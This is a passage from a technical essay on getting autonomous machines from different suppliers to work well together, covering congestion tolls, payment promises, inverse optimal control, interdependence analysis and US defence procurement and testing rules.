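This toll is the second term of the marginal cost described earlier, so a vehicle that adds it to its travel time chooses the same route as an altruistic vehicle would. In the tunnel example, the toll is $x$, and half the fleet takes the ring road, which is the best split.

A toll can also take the form of added travel time. If a sealed vehicle picks the fastest route on its map, the integrator can add half an hour to the tunnel's travel time on that map. But this false figure might lead a robot that checks its battery against predicted travel times to refuse trips it could easily make.

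*Can Taxes Improve Congestion on All Networks?* (Brown and Marden, 2019) points out that each toll depends only on its own stretch of road. This is a large practical advantage because nobody needs to know the rest of the network, and the tolls remain correct if a road closes. If every user weighs tolls and time equally, the tolls produce the best outcome on any network.

Tolls can fail when users differ in how they respond to them. Let $s$ be a machine's sensitivity to tolls, so that it chooses the route with the lowest $\ell(x) + s\,\tau(x)$. A machine with no input for prices has $s = 0$ and ignores every toll. In Brown and Marden's example, which has the same layout as the yard with the three-hour bypass, half the fleet ignores the tolls. The other half faces an hour's toll at either narrow gate, which makes a normal route cost as much as the bypass. Those vehicles can all end up on the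 bypass, which again raises the average trip from two hours to two and a half.

A better toll formula won't remove the risk if each road computes its toll locally. Brown and Marden prove that when sensitivity to tolls can be as low as zero, any such formula that improves the worst case over all networks must make some network perform worse than it would without tolls (a perversity index above 1).

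Safe tolls exist for parallel routes that every vehicle can use. The best are marginal-cost tolls scaled to the vehicle most sensitive to tolls. If every vehicle in the tunnel example counted a minute of toll as ten minutes of travel, the standard toll would leave only one eleventh of the fleet in the tunnel and make the average trip 55 minutes. A toll one tenth as high would bring the average back to 45 minutes.

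An integrator can test whether a sealed machine responds to prices by raising a price and watching what the machine does. Harm can come from the mix of responsive and unresponsive machines, so testing only the responsive ones would miss it.

### Promises that may cost nothing

A promise of payment sometimes works without anyone having to pay, whereas a toll has to apply every time. In *K-Implementation*, Monderer and Tennenholtz (2004) consider an outsider who can't change the rules of a game, forbid any action or fine anyone, but can credibly promise to pay for particular outcomes.

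In the paper's example, two agents each choose a fast or a slow server. An agent alone on the fast server gets 6, and one alone on the slow server gets 4. If both choose the same server, its speed halves. The outsider wants them to choose different servers, so it promises agent 1 a payment of 10 if both choose the fast server, and agent 2 a payment of 10 if both choose the slow one.

| Agent 1, agent 2 | Payoffs without promises | Payoffs with promises |
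|---|---|---|
| Fast, fast | 3, 3 | **13**, 3 |
| Fast, slow | 6, 4 | 6, 4 |
| Slow, fast | 4, 6 | 4, 6 |
| Slow, slow | 2, 2 | 2, **12** |

Agent 1 now does better on the fast server and agent 2 on the slow one, whatever the other agent does. They therefore choose different servers, and neither payment is owed.

An outcome has a *k-implementation* if promises can bring it about at an actual cost of no more than $k$. The lowest possible cost of a single outcome $z$ is

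$$k(z) = \sum_i \max_{x_i}\big[U_i(x_i, z_{-i}) - U_i(z_i, z_{-i})\big].$$

This cost is the sum of what each agent would gain by abandoning $z$ while the others stick to it, so it is zero exactly when $z$ is a Nash equilibrium. Promises of payment can therefore steer agents from a bad equilibrium to a good one at no cost, but steering them to an outcome that isn't an equilibrium always costs money.

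For the two prisoners, mutual silence isn't an equilibrium. Each would save a year by testifying, so the outsider has to offer them compensation worth two years in total. That equals the two years the pair saves by staying silent compared with both testifying, so there is no net gain. Compensation is more worthwhile for the search drones, because a drone gives up 4 by searching B instead of A, while the team gains 6.

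The method requires little reasoning from the agents, which only have to avoid an option when another is never worse and sometimes better. But the integrator has to know the payoffs and observe the choices, and the agents have to know about the promised payment, believe it and count it in their objective. A sealed drone that scores areas from its map can't take a promise into account. Its integrator could instead list B as worth 11 on that drone's map, which works like a payment but costs no money. Promises may work better on the suppliers and operators who choose a machine's settings, because they respond to money.

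### Planning for several machines at once

Some bad arrangements persist because no single change can fix them. In the example with areas A, B and C, the team could get from 1 to 2 only if both machines moved at the same time.

In a *k-strong Nash equilibrium*, no group of up to $k$ machines can improve the result by changing their actions together. With $k = 1$ this is an ordinary equilibrium, and with $k$ equal to the size of the team it is the best possible outcome. The theory requires every group to pursue the same objective, and machines that cannot be changed generally won't. But an integrator who assigns the tasks can search for such an equilibrium in planning software, trying changes to one machine's task, then to the tasks of pairs, and so on, and send the machines only the final assignment.

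Ferguson and colleagues' 2023 work on coalitions gives a linear program for the exact guarantee in resource allocation. For covering tasks, where an area counts once however many machines search it, we can solve the program by hand. Let

$$g = \frac{k-1}{n-1},$$

where $n$ is the number of machines. The efficiency guarantee is then $1/(2-g)$.

Ferguson, Paccagnan and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gap Between Central and Local Decision-Making*, do the same for congestion when every group minimises the team's total delay. With linear delays, their programs give a price of anarchy of $3-2g$. These are the figures for a team of 20:

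| Largest group that can change together | Covering: efficiency guarantee | Linear congestion: price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 2.89 |
| 6 | 0.58 | 2.47 |
| 11 | 0.68 | 1.95 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Moving machines in pairs barely improves the guarantee in a large team. It was enough with areas A, B and C because the pair was the whole team. In congestion, selfish machines that choose alone have a limit of 2.5. In a team of 20, machines that share the team's objective must choose in groups of at least six to have a better guarantee than that. The best possible objective for machines that choose alone lowers the limit to about 2.012, which the shared objective beats only with groups of at least 11.

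Larger groups also require more computation. Ferguson, Paccagnan and colleagues (2023), in *Collaborative Decision-Making and the k-Strong Price of Anarchy in Common Interest Games*, count the assignments that a planner has to compare in each round of the search. If 20 machines have five options each, a round takes 4,750 comparisons for pairs and about 606 million for groups of six. In the worst case, the search is slow for any group size. But if the planner picks groups at random, it still has a guarantee on the average value during the search, even if it has to stop early. This guarantee is roughly half as strong as the one for a finished search.

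The table shows worst cases, and a real team may gain far more from checking pairs. Checking them takes little enough effort to try first.

### Working out a hidden objective

To set a toll or a promise, an integrator needs some idea of a machine's objective, which the supplier may not disclose. Molloy's Australian Army Research Centre article mentions systems that infer an agent's intentions from its actions. *Inverse optimal control* does this for one machine by assuming that its behaviour minimises some objective function and searching for that function.

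Karg, Kienzle and colleagues (2024), in *Trustworthiness of Optimality Condition Violation in Inverse Dynamic Game Methods*, set out the usual equations. Let $x$ be the state of the system, such as a position, let $u$ be the machine's control, and let the state change as $\dot x = f(x,u)$. The engineer assumes that the machine minimises a weighted sum of known features $\phi$, such as energy use and distance from a line, with unknown weights $\theta$:

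$$J = \int \theta^\top \phi(x,u)\,dt.$$

The *Hamiltonian* combines this cost with the motion,

$$H = \theta^\top\phi(x,u) + \psi^\top f(x,u),$$

where $\psi$ measures how much a small change in the state would add to future costs. If the behaviour is optimal, two conditions hold at every moment:

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial u} = 0, \qquad \dot\psi = -\frac{\partial H}{\partial x}.$$

An engineer who designs a machine knows $\theta$ and solves for the behaviour. Inverse optimal control starts with recorded behaviour and finds the $\theta$ and $\psi$ that violate the two conditions least:

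$$\min_{\theta,\,\psi} \int \left\|\frac{\partial H}{\partial u}\right\|^2 + \left\|\dot\psi + \frac{\partial H}{\partial x}\right\|^2 dt.$$

Suppose a tug continuously adjusts its push on a barge so that it doesn't overshoot. The barge is $x$ metres off its line and moves at the speed the tug chooses, so $\dot x = u$. The engineer assumes a cost function of $u^2 + \theta x^2$, where $\theta$ is the weight on offset relative to effort, and records that the tug always chooses $u = -2x$.

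1. The Hamiltonian is $H = u^2 + \theta x^2 + \psi u$.
2. The first condition is $2u + \psi = 0$, so $\psi = -2u = 4x$.
3. It follows that $\dot\psi = 4\dot x = -8x$. The second condition requires $\dot\psi = -2\theta x$, so $\theta = 4$.

The method recovers weights only up to a common factor. A tug that minimises $10u^2 + 40x^2$ behaves the same as one that minimises $u^2 + 4x^2$. This doesn't matter when the integrator sets a toll, because only the ratio of the weights on time and price affects the choice of route. But the method can't solve the ship's arbitration problem, which requires the two machines' weights to be on a common scale.

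An *inverse dynamic game* extends the idea to several machines. The state depends on every machine's controls, each machine has its own $\theta_i$ and $\psi_i$, and the engineer assumes that the recorded behaviour is a Nash equilibrium. Once all the movements have been recorded, the engineer can do the calculation separately for each machine.

The answer depends on what the engineer assumes about how the machines reason. *Inverse Dynamic Games Based on Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Inga, Bischoff and colleagues, 2019) presents separate methods for machines that cooperate, machines at an equilibrium where each commits to a schedule, and machines at an equilibrium where each reacts to the current state. An example with two identical tugs pushing one barge shows how much this assumption matters. Suppose each tug's push adds to the barge's speed.

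| Assumption about each tug | Push per metre of offset, if $\theta = 4$ | Weight inferred, if each tug pushes 1 per metre |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the other tug | 2.00 | 1 |
| Commits to a schedule, at equilibrium | 1.41 | 2 |
| Reacts to the current offset, at equilibrium | 1.15 | 3 |

Each assumption gives the same push of 2 per metre when a tug works alone, so even a perfect estimate from a solo trial only narrows the push in a pair to between 1.15 and 2. Observing the pair doesn't identify the weight either, because weights of 1, 2 and 3 all fit the same recording. Two tugs that cooperated by minimising the sum of their cost functions would behave exactly like two that ignored each other.

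Several objectives can fit the same behaviour even if the assumption about reasoning is right. In *Solution Sets for Inverse Infinite-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Descriptor Differential Games*, Kumar and Reddy (2026) describe all the cost functions in one class that fit the observed behaviour. Reporting only one would hide this ambiguity. They also warn that physical constraints can look like preferences. A robot that keeps to the middle of a narrow aisle may have an objective that favours the middle, or it may have no room to move elsewhere. Such constraints can enlarge the set of objectives that fit.

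*A Forward-Inverse Dynamic Game Framework for Enhanced Multi-Agent Trajectory Planning* (2026) treats the problem as a search for the weights that make the recorded behaviour most likely. This search can return the wrong weights when several sets fit equally well, according to *Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations* (2026), which instead estimates a probability for each possible set. Machines may also act on mistaken beliefs about each other. *Level-2 Inverse Games for Inferring Agents' Estimates of Others' Objectives* (2025) tries to infer those beliefs too.

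The list of features can also be wrong. If the tug's maker included a penalty for noise but the engineer left it off the list, the method will spread the penalty's effect over the other weights. Karg and colleagues show that an engineer can't judge from the size of the remaining violation whether the assumed form is right. A safer check is to simulate a machine with the estimated objective and compare its movements with the recorded ones.

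An integrator may not need to know the machines' true objectives. *Inverse linear-quadratic nonzero-sum differential games* (2023) addresses the problem of finding any set of cost functions that leads to the same control rules as the original. These cost functions are enough to predict how the same machines will behave in the same conditions, but they may mislead an integrator about how the machines will respond to a toll or a new teammate.

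The search drones show the same limit without calculus. A drone that counts an area's full value and a drone that counts only its own marginal contribution both fly to A when they are alone, so solo flights can't distinguish them, however many are run. A single flight with another drone already over A would distinguish them if the drone under test can detect the other one.

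## How should such machines be specified, tested and bought?

A buyer has the most influence before signing a contract, while suppliers are still competing and can change their designs. Most of the measures below cost little at that stage but become difficult once the machines arrive. Testing machines together has the best evidence, because language models' solo results poorly predicted how they performed with a difficult teammate. Most of the other measures are supported by argument rather than evidence.

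### Before the contract

The buyer first needs a team objective that someone can calculate after a trial. For the two search drones, "the total value of the areas searched, counting each area once" works because an evaluator can add it up from the flight logs. "Search the site efficiently" is too vague to calculate.

The next step is to list which machines depend on which. US rules already require part of this list. A law of January 2021, reproduced in the notes to the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, required the Pentagon to make each weapon programme identify its separable systems, the information they should exchange, and which of them should communicate by default, including with systems in other weapons. Such a list would include a radio link between two tugs but not the fact that both push the same barge, because no message passes through the barge.

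*Interdependence analysis* looks for dependence of every kind. Nagy and Miller (2021), in *Interdependence Analysis for Artificial Intelligence System Safety*, describe it as a table that an analyst fills in for each task:

1. Break the job into tasks, and list the abilities that each task needs.
2. Colour each team member's ability to do the task. Green means it can, yellow that it is less than perfectly reliable, orange that it has some ability but not enough, and red that it has none.
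3. Write down who must be able to *observe*, *predict* and *direct* whom for the task to succeed.
4. Count the different ways the team could complete the task. If there is only one, the task has a single point of failure.

Nagy and Miller apply the method to a person supervising delivery robots, but it works for two machines as well. Here is an invented example, in which a scout drone and a supply vehicle come from different makers:

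| Task | Vehicle | Drone | What the pair needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find an open route | Orange | Green | The vehicle can observe the drone's map |
| Scout ahead of the vehicle | Red | Green | The drone can predict the vehicle's next turn |
| Notice that a route has closed | Yellow | Yellow | The drone can direct the vehicle to stop |

The first two tasks depend entirely on the drone, so the buyer needs a spare drone or a vehicle with better sensors. The buyer can copy the last column into the two specifications with little change.

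Nagy and Miller acknowledge that the colours are subjective, and they don't compare teams whose designers used the table with teams whose designers didn't. The argument for the method is that it makes an analyst consider every pairing of task and machine, which seems worth a few days' work before a large purchase.

### Joint activity graphs

A table can't tell a machine what to do when a teammate breaks down halfway through a job. *Joint activity graphs* put similar information into a form that software can run. *Interdependence design principles in practice* (2022), from the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition in Florida, defines each activity in the graph by five things:

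- its smaller activities
- its inputs
- its outputs
- *bindings*, which connect one activity's output to another's input
- a *synthesis function*, which works out the result of the whole activity from the results of its parts

In the supply example, "deliver the load" would contain "find a route" and "drive the route". A binding carries the route from the first activity to the second, and the synthesis function is "and", because delivery succeeds only if both parts do. If the drone later finds a blocked road, the binding shows that whichever machine is driving that route needs the update.

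The graph leaves out who does what. A program called an engine tracks which machines are taking part in each activity and applies a strategy that the designer supplies.

The researchers tried this in a version of capture the flag. Drones fetched the enemy's flag and carried ground mines into position, and they could send an enemy drone back to its base by outnumbering it. In simulation, the researchers used the same graph for teams of 5 to 23 machines. Space and safety limited the games with real hardware to five or six machines a side.

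When two drones went for the same mine, they saw from the record of who was taking part that they had to negotiate, and one chose another mine. When every attacker had been sent back to base, another drone noticed that nobody was going for the flag and took over. In one such switch, a drone abandoned its old task but kept hold of the mine, then repeatedly tried to pick up the flag with no free gripper. The designers concluded that a task needs a clean-up procedure for interruptions, a requirement that would be useful in any specification.

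Teams whose machines made decisions separately did at least as well as centrally controlled teams, and coped better with lost communications and lost machines. But the researchers don't give scores for this comparison, and they built all the machines themselves. To use the method with bought machines, an integrator would need each supplier to connect its product to an engine and report what the product is doing.

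### Looking for failures on paper

*Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) starts from how a team might fail, whereas both previous methods describe how it should work. ("Left shifting" means doing something earlier in a project.) The analyst draws each party's activities in a separate lane, marks every point where one lane feeds another, and asks a standard set of questions there. How often is the output acceptable? Do the errors follow a pattern? Does the same input always give the same output? How much does a small change in the input change the output? Does the output come with a measure of confidence? What happens near the edge of the conditions the designer had in mind? The analyst then adapts each possible failure to the application and traces its causes and effects through the diagram.

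In an invented example, software recommends a landing order to an air traffic controller after an aircraft asks for an unplanned landing. Asking the question about small changes shows that the recommended order might keep changing. A controller who can't keep up with the changes may start to ignore the software or accept its advice without understanding it.

The method covers a person working with a machine, but its questions apply equally well between machines. Larwood and colleagues point out that two unstable systems in sequence can amplify each other. Suppose a drone's map marks a road as open when its confidence is above 50 per cent and closed below that. If the confidence wavers around 50, a vehicle following the map could turn back repeatedly. One remedy is to mark the road closed only below 45 per cent and reopen it only above 55. The paper reports no measured benefit, but spending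 an afternoon working through a diagram costs far less than finding this fault in two finished machines.

### What US rules put in the contract

American law has concentrated on interfaces. It requires defence programmes to use a *modular open systems approach* "to the maximum extent practicable". This approach divides a system into modules with well-defined connections, so the buyer can replace one company's module with another's. The Air Force's architecture for its drones is one example.

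The 2021 law called for contracts that make suppliers deliver a machine-readable description of how values pass through an interface, a machine-readable account of how the interface relates to existing standards, and documents explaining what each field means. The documents matter because data in a shared format can still be misunderstood. CNA traces naval interoperability problems to combat systems that misinterpret or miss each other's messages, although all the messages are supposed to follow common standards. The U.S. Code also requires officials to confirm, before approving development, that the government has arranged to get the intellectual property rights it needs in the main interfaces.

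Congress loosened one part of these rules in December 2025. The law had favoured widely supported standards, but the current text, in PolicyRisk's *Requirements Relating to Availability of Major System Interfaces*, instead requires suppliers to provide the documents a third party needs to connect its own modules to their interfaces. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *FY2026 NDAA Executive Summary* had proposed non-proprietary, machine-readable interfaces "without specifying consensus-based standards", and War on the Rocks reports that programmes must now use such interfaces. Two suppliers could therefore deliver different, well-documented interfaces, and the integrator would have to write a converter, as the Intelligent Ship's developers did.

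### How well do programmes follow the rules?

The main public check on the modular open approach is *Weapon Systems Acquisition*, a January 2025 audit by the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress. Of the 20 programmes it examined, 14 reported using the approach to at least some extent. None of the 20 could produce a formal analysis of the approach's costs and benefits.

Programmes that rejected open designs mostly cited cost and delay. The team fitting a new radar to the B-52 bomber had planned an open design, but dropped it after estimating that it would add $40 million to $60 million to the cost and might delay the radar. The programme still slipped by ten months because of test failures and other problems.

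GAO objects that such decisions consider only the cost of buying a system, which may be about 30 per cent of its lifetime cost. Suppose a system costs $300 million to buy and $700 million to run and maintain. If open interfaces add 10 per cent, or $30 million, to the purchase price, they must cut later costs by about 4.3 per cent to pay for themselves. It is uncertain whether they would. When the auditors asked for evidence, officials provided a consultant's analysis that nobody had validated and a study from a graduate programme.

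Better evidence may come from two missiles derived from the same design. The Navy decided against a modular open approach for its version, while the Air Force's leaders insisted on one for theirs. Comparing the cost of upgrading each missile should eventually show whether the extra work was worthwhile, although the missiles differ in other ways.

Follow-up has been slow. The page that tracks GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2025) listed three of the audit's 14 recommendations as implemented as of August 2026. In June, a Pentagon representative told the auditors that the department wasn't working on a method for estimating costs and planned to stop setting these requirements in policy. Its leaders would instead tell every programme to adopt the approach and make it a core part of requests for bids.

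### Terms that reach the decision rule

Interface rules don't cover how a machine makes its choices. A contract could go further with five terms. The objections in this table are ones that a supplier might reasonably raise:

| Term | What the integrator gains | Likely objection | Possible compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A simulation model | Joint trials before delivery | Rivals could copy the decision rule | A sealed program that runs but can't be read |
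| Disclosure of the machine objective | A check for conflicts with other machines | It is a trade secret | The machine scores options that the integrator submits |
| Adjustable parameters | A way to retune the machine for a team | The supplier can't vouch for untested settings | A limited range that the supplier has tested |
| Notice of updates | Time to repeat joint tests | Security fixes can't wait | Notice only for changes to the decision rule |
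| The right to test with competitors' products | Evidence about the actual team | Rivals could learn its weaknesses | A neutral laboratory that shows each supplier only its own data |

Openness raises fears of losing secrets. Tate and Sparrow (2018) warn in *Acquisition Challenges of Autonomous Systems* that a vendor may see test instruments inside its software as an attempt to take intellectual property that the contract doesn't cover. After the 2025 changes, the law firm Crowell & Moring told contractors in *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* to expect requests to sell the government broader data rights, even for commercial products. Programme officials told GAO that publicly available interfaces could help an enemy find weaknesses.

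Two ideas in the interface rules would make these terms easier to accept. Outside companies that receive interface data from the government may not share or use it without authorisation, and a contract could protect a machine's objective in the same way. GAO also notes that a system can count as open without opening every connection. Programmes should concentrate on the connections that are likely to change, to fail or to matter for working with other systems. By the same reasoning, a tug's maker could disclose what share of the barge's offset the tug corrects and keep its method for estimating the wind private.

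Standard wording would help smaller buyers. The Air Force wrote standard contract language for the architecture it chose for its air-launched weapons, and built tools to check that a weapon's interfaces accept compliant parts. Officials told GAO that companies have since used the architecture in bids to the Navy without being asked. Nobody seems to have measured the effect of any of the five terms in the table. I would start with the simulation model, because it lets an integrator look for harmful interactions without understanding the machine's decision rule.

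### Too many combinations to test

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) extends interoperability testing to teams of systems that different developers built independently. It recommends starting with single components and working up to teams. This is difficult because there are many possible teams. With $n$ types of machine, there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs and $2^n - n - 1$ combinations of two or more types.

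| Types of machine | Pairs | Combinations of two or more | Pairs reopened by one update | Combinations reopened by one update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 26 | 4 | 15 |
| 10 | 45 | 1,013 | 9 | 511 |
| 20 | 190 | 1,048,555 | 19 | 524,287 |

These figures don't even allow for several machines of the same type.

The mission plan can remove many combinations from testing. If five of the ten types serve at one site and five at another, and the two groups never affect each other, only 20 pairs and 52 combinations remain. The dependency list shows which of those to test first, starting with machines that share a weapon, a narrow route or a radio channel.

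Larger tests can cover several pairs at once. Evaluators can divide the ten types into groups of 3, 3, 2 and 2, and test each pair of groups together. Six tests, with four to six types in each, then cover every pair of types at least once. However, a poor result doesn't identify the pair responsible, so the evaluators have to split up the team and test again. A fault between two machines may also stay hidden if a third keeps them apart.

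Pair tests can miss faults as well. Suppose three makers each sell a tug that corrects 0.8 of a barge's offset with each push. One tug alone leaves 0.2 of the offset after each push. Any two pushing together overshoot and leave 0.6 of it on the other side of the line, but the barge still settles. All three together multiply the offset by −1.4, so the swings grow, a fault that tests of single tugs and pairs would miss.

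The Department of Defense calls integration testing necessary but not sufficient for finding out how systems will behave together. It advises testers to run large batches of cheap tests first and save the expensive ones for conditions where the result is in doubt, since they learn little from a test that a machine is sure to pass or fail. Testers would have known where to look with the tugs, because the swings were clearly larger with two tugs than with one.

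### Shared simulators and formal contracts

Testing cheaply requires a simulator. CNAS recommends that military testers use common modelling and simulation tools alongside live trials, arguing that shared tools push engineers towards compatible designs even if they never coordinate directly. After the Intelligent Ship trials, Tate and colleagues similarly thought that simulators shared by government and industry would have allowed earlier testing of new components and made the evaluation events less risky. They also advise keeping integration, debugging, training and evaluation separate, so that the evaluation doesn't measure the operators' inexperience.

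This judgement comes from people who ran a difficult trial, but they had no second trial with a shared simulator to compare. An error in a shared simulator can also affect every supplier's drones. If it simulates every drone with perfect sensors, for example, all the suppliers may tune their drones never to search an area twice, which is the wrong choice when real sensors are poor.

Some combinations don't need to be tested. In engineering, a *formal contract* between components states what each one guarantees, provided that the others keep to stated limits. The barge settles if the tugs' corrections add up to less than 2. An integrator with three tugs could set a total of 1.8 and require each tug to guarantee a correction of no more than 0.6, on the assumption that the other two do the same. Checking each tug separately then covers every pair and the full team. The total also stays below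 2 if a tug breaks down.

The proof holds only if its assumptions do. If the tugs worked from measurements that were one round old, the limit would fall from 2 to 1, and a total of 1.8 would make the barge swing further each round. Other kinds of failure are hard to cover in a contract. For example, without comparing two makers' cameras, nobody can guarantee that they will make different mistakes. During the mission, an onboard monitor could enforce any limits that the integrator can state. The Department of Defense recommends such monitoring, which it calls *runtime assurance*.

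### Two measures of a team

A joint test needs a score. Another report by CNAS (2025) warns that technical measures of a module or a system may not correspond to performance in operation. Two simple measures of the whole team would help. Let $V(N)$ be the average value that the full team $N$ achieves, and let $V_{\text{best}}$ be the value of the best plan that anyone has found for the same machines. The first measure is the share

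$$S = \frac{V(N)}{V_{\text{best}}}.$$

The second is marginal contribution again, this time for the whole machine $i$ instead of one of its actions:

$$D_i = V(N) - V(N \text{ without } i).$$

A negative $D_i$ means the team does better without the machine. The integrator can calculate either measure without access to anyone's software, but usually needs a simulator to find a good plan.

In this invented example, four machines from four suppliers search a site. The best plan that the integrator has found is worth 80.

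| Team | Average value | Change due to the missing machine |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 60 | |
| Without A | 45 | +15 |
| Without B | 52 | +8 |
| Without C | 60 | 0 |
| Without D | 66 | −6 |

The team achieves 60/80, or 75 per cent, of the best value found. Machine D makes the team worse, perhaps by jamming a radio or blocking a route. Removing B alone lowers the team's value by 8, and removing C alone does not change it. But suppose removing both lowers it by 25, to 35. C is B's backup, and an integrator who paid each supplier according to $D_i$ would pay nothing for C.

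Before sending D back, the integrator should look for the best plan without it. If that plan is worth 70, compared with 80 for the full team's best plan, D could add up to 10 in a better role. The other three machines already achieve 66 out of 70, or 94 per cent, so dropping D would greatly increase the share of its best value that the team achieves, but would lower that best value. To avoid rewarding this, the integrator should keep dividing by 80.

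Each measure shows something that the other misses. When both original search drones fly to A, removing either one changes nothing, so $D_i$ is zero for both and does not show that 6 more is available at B. The share, 10/16, does show this loss. It may still overstate the team's performance, because the best plan found may not be the best possible.

Detecting a small difference takes many runs. If results have a standard deviation of 12 points between runs, ten runs with D and ten without give a standard error of about 5.4 for the difference, almost as large as the 6-point effect. Reducing it to 2 would take 72 runs of each. Using the same simulated scenarios with and without the machine should reduce the number of runs needed. Neither measure has a record of improving purchases, so a buyer should try them on a small team before writing them into a contract.

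### Paying for surprises and updates

Tate and Sparrow argue that autonomy causes problems throughout defence procurement. Engineers can calculate what a bridge will carry before anyone builds it, but no comparable theory predicts how an autonomous system will perform from its algorithms and training data, so developers have to experiment. The Pentagon's process assumes that most experiments end before full development starts, so its usual methods will underestimate the time and money that an autonomous system needs. Standard ways of choosing a few representative tests also work less well, because they assume that performance changes smoothly between the tested conditions.

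Tate and Sparrow concentrate on single systems and their human partners, and they rely on reasoning rather than cost records. Their case is stronger for a mixed team, in which a small change to one tug can make a steady barge swing. They propose that testers trust a system only after trying as hard as they can to show that it is unreliable, which means that a buyer who follows this advice has to pay for tests that may find nothing.

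CNAS recommends that programmes whose systems appear together in military plans discuss compatibility early in development, under leaders with the authority to require this. It also says testing authorities should coordinate their policies and certify that the finished systems are compatible enough. CNAS bases these recommendations on case studies and a review of current work, so their effect on actual purchases is unknown.

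Testing continues after delivery. Tate and Sparrow point out that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons already required new tests after any change to a fielded system, to make sure that its critical safety features still worked. A mixed team also needs joint tests after a change, and the number of tests depends partly on when suppliers release their updates. Suppose each of the ten types receives four updates a year. In the scheme of six group tests, each type takes part in three. If the updates arrive separately, the integrator has to run 120 tests a year. If all the suppliers release their updates together once a quarter, the integrator can repeat the six tests each time, for a total of 24 a year. Urgent security fixes would still have to go out between those dates.
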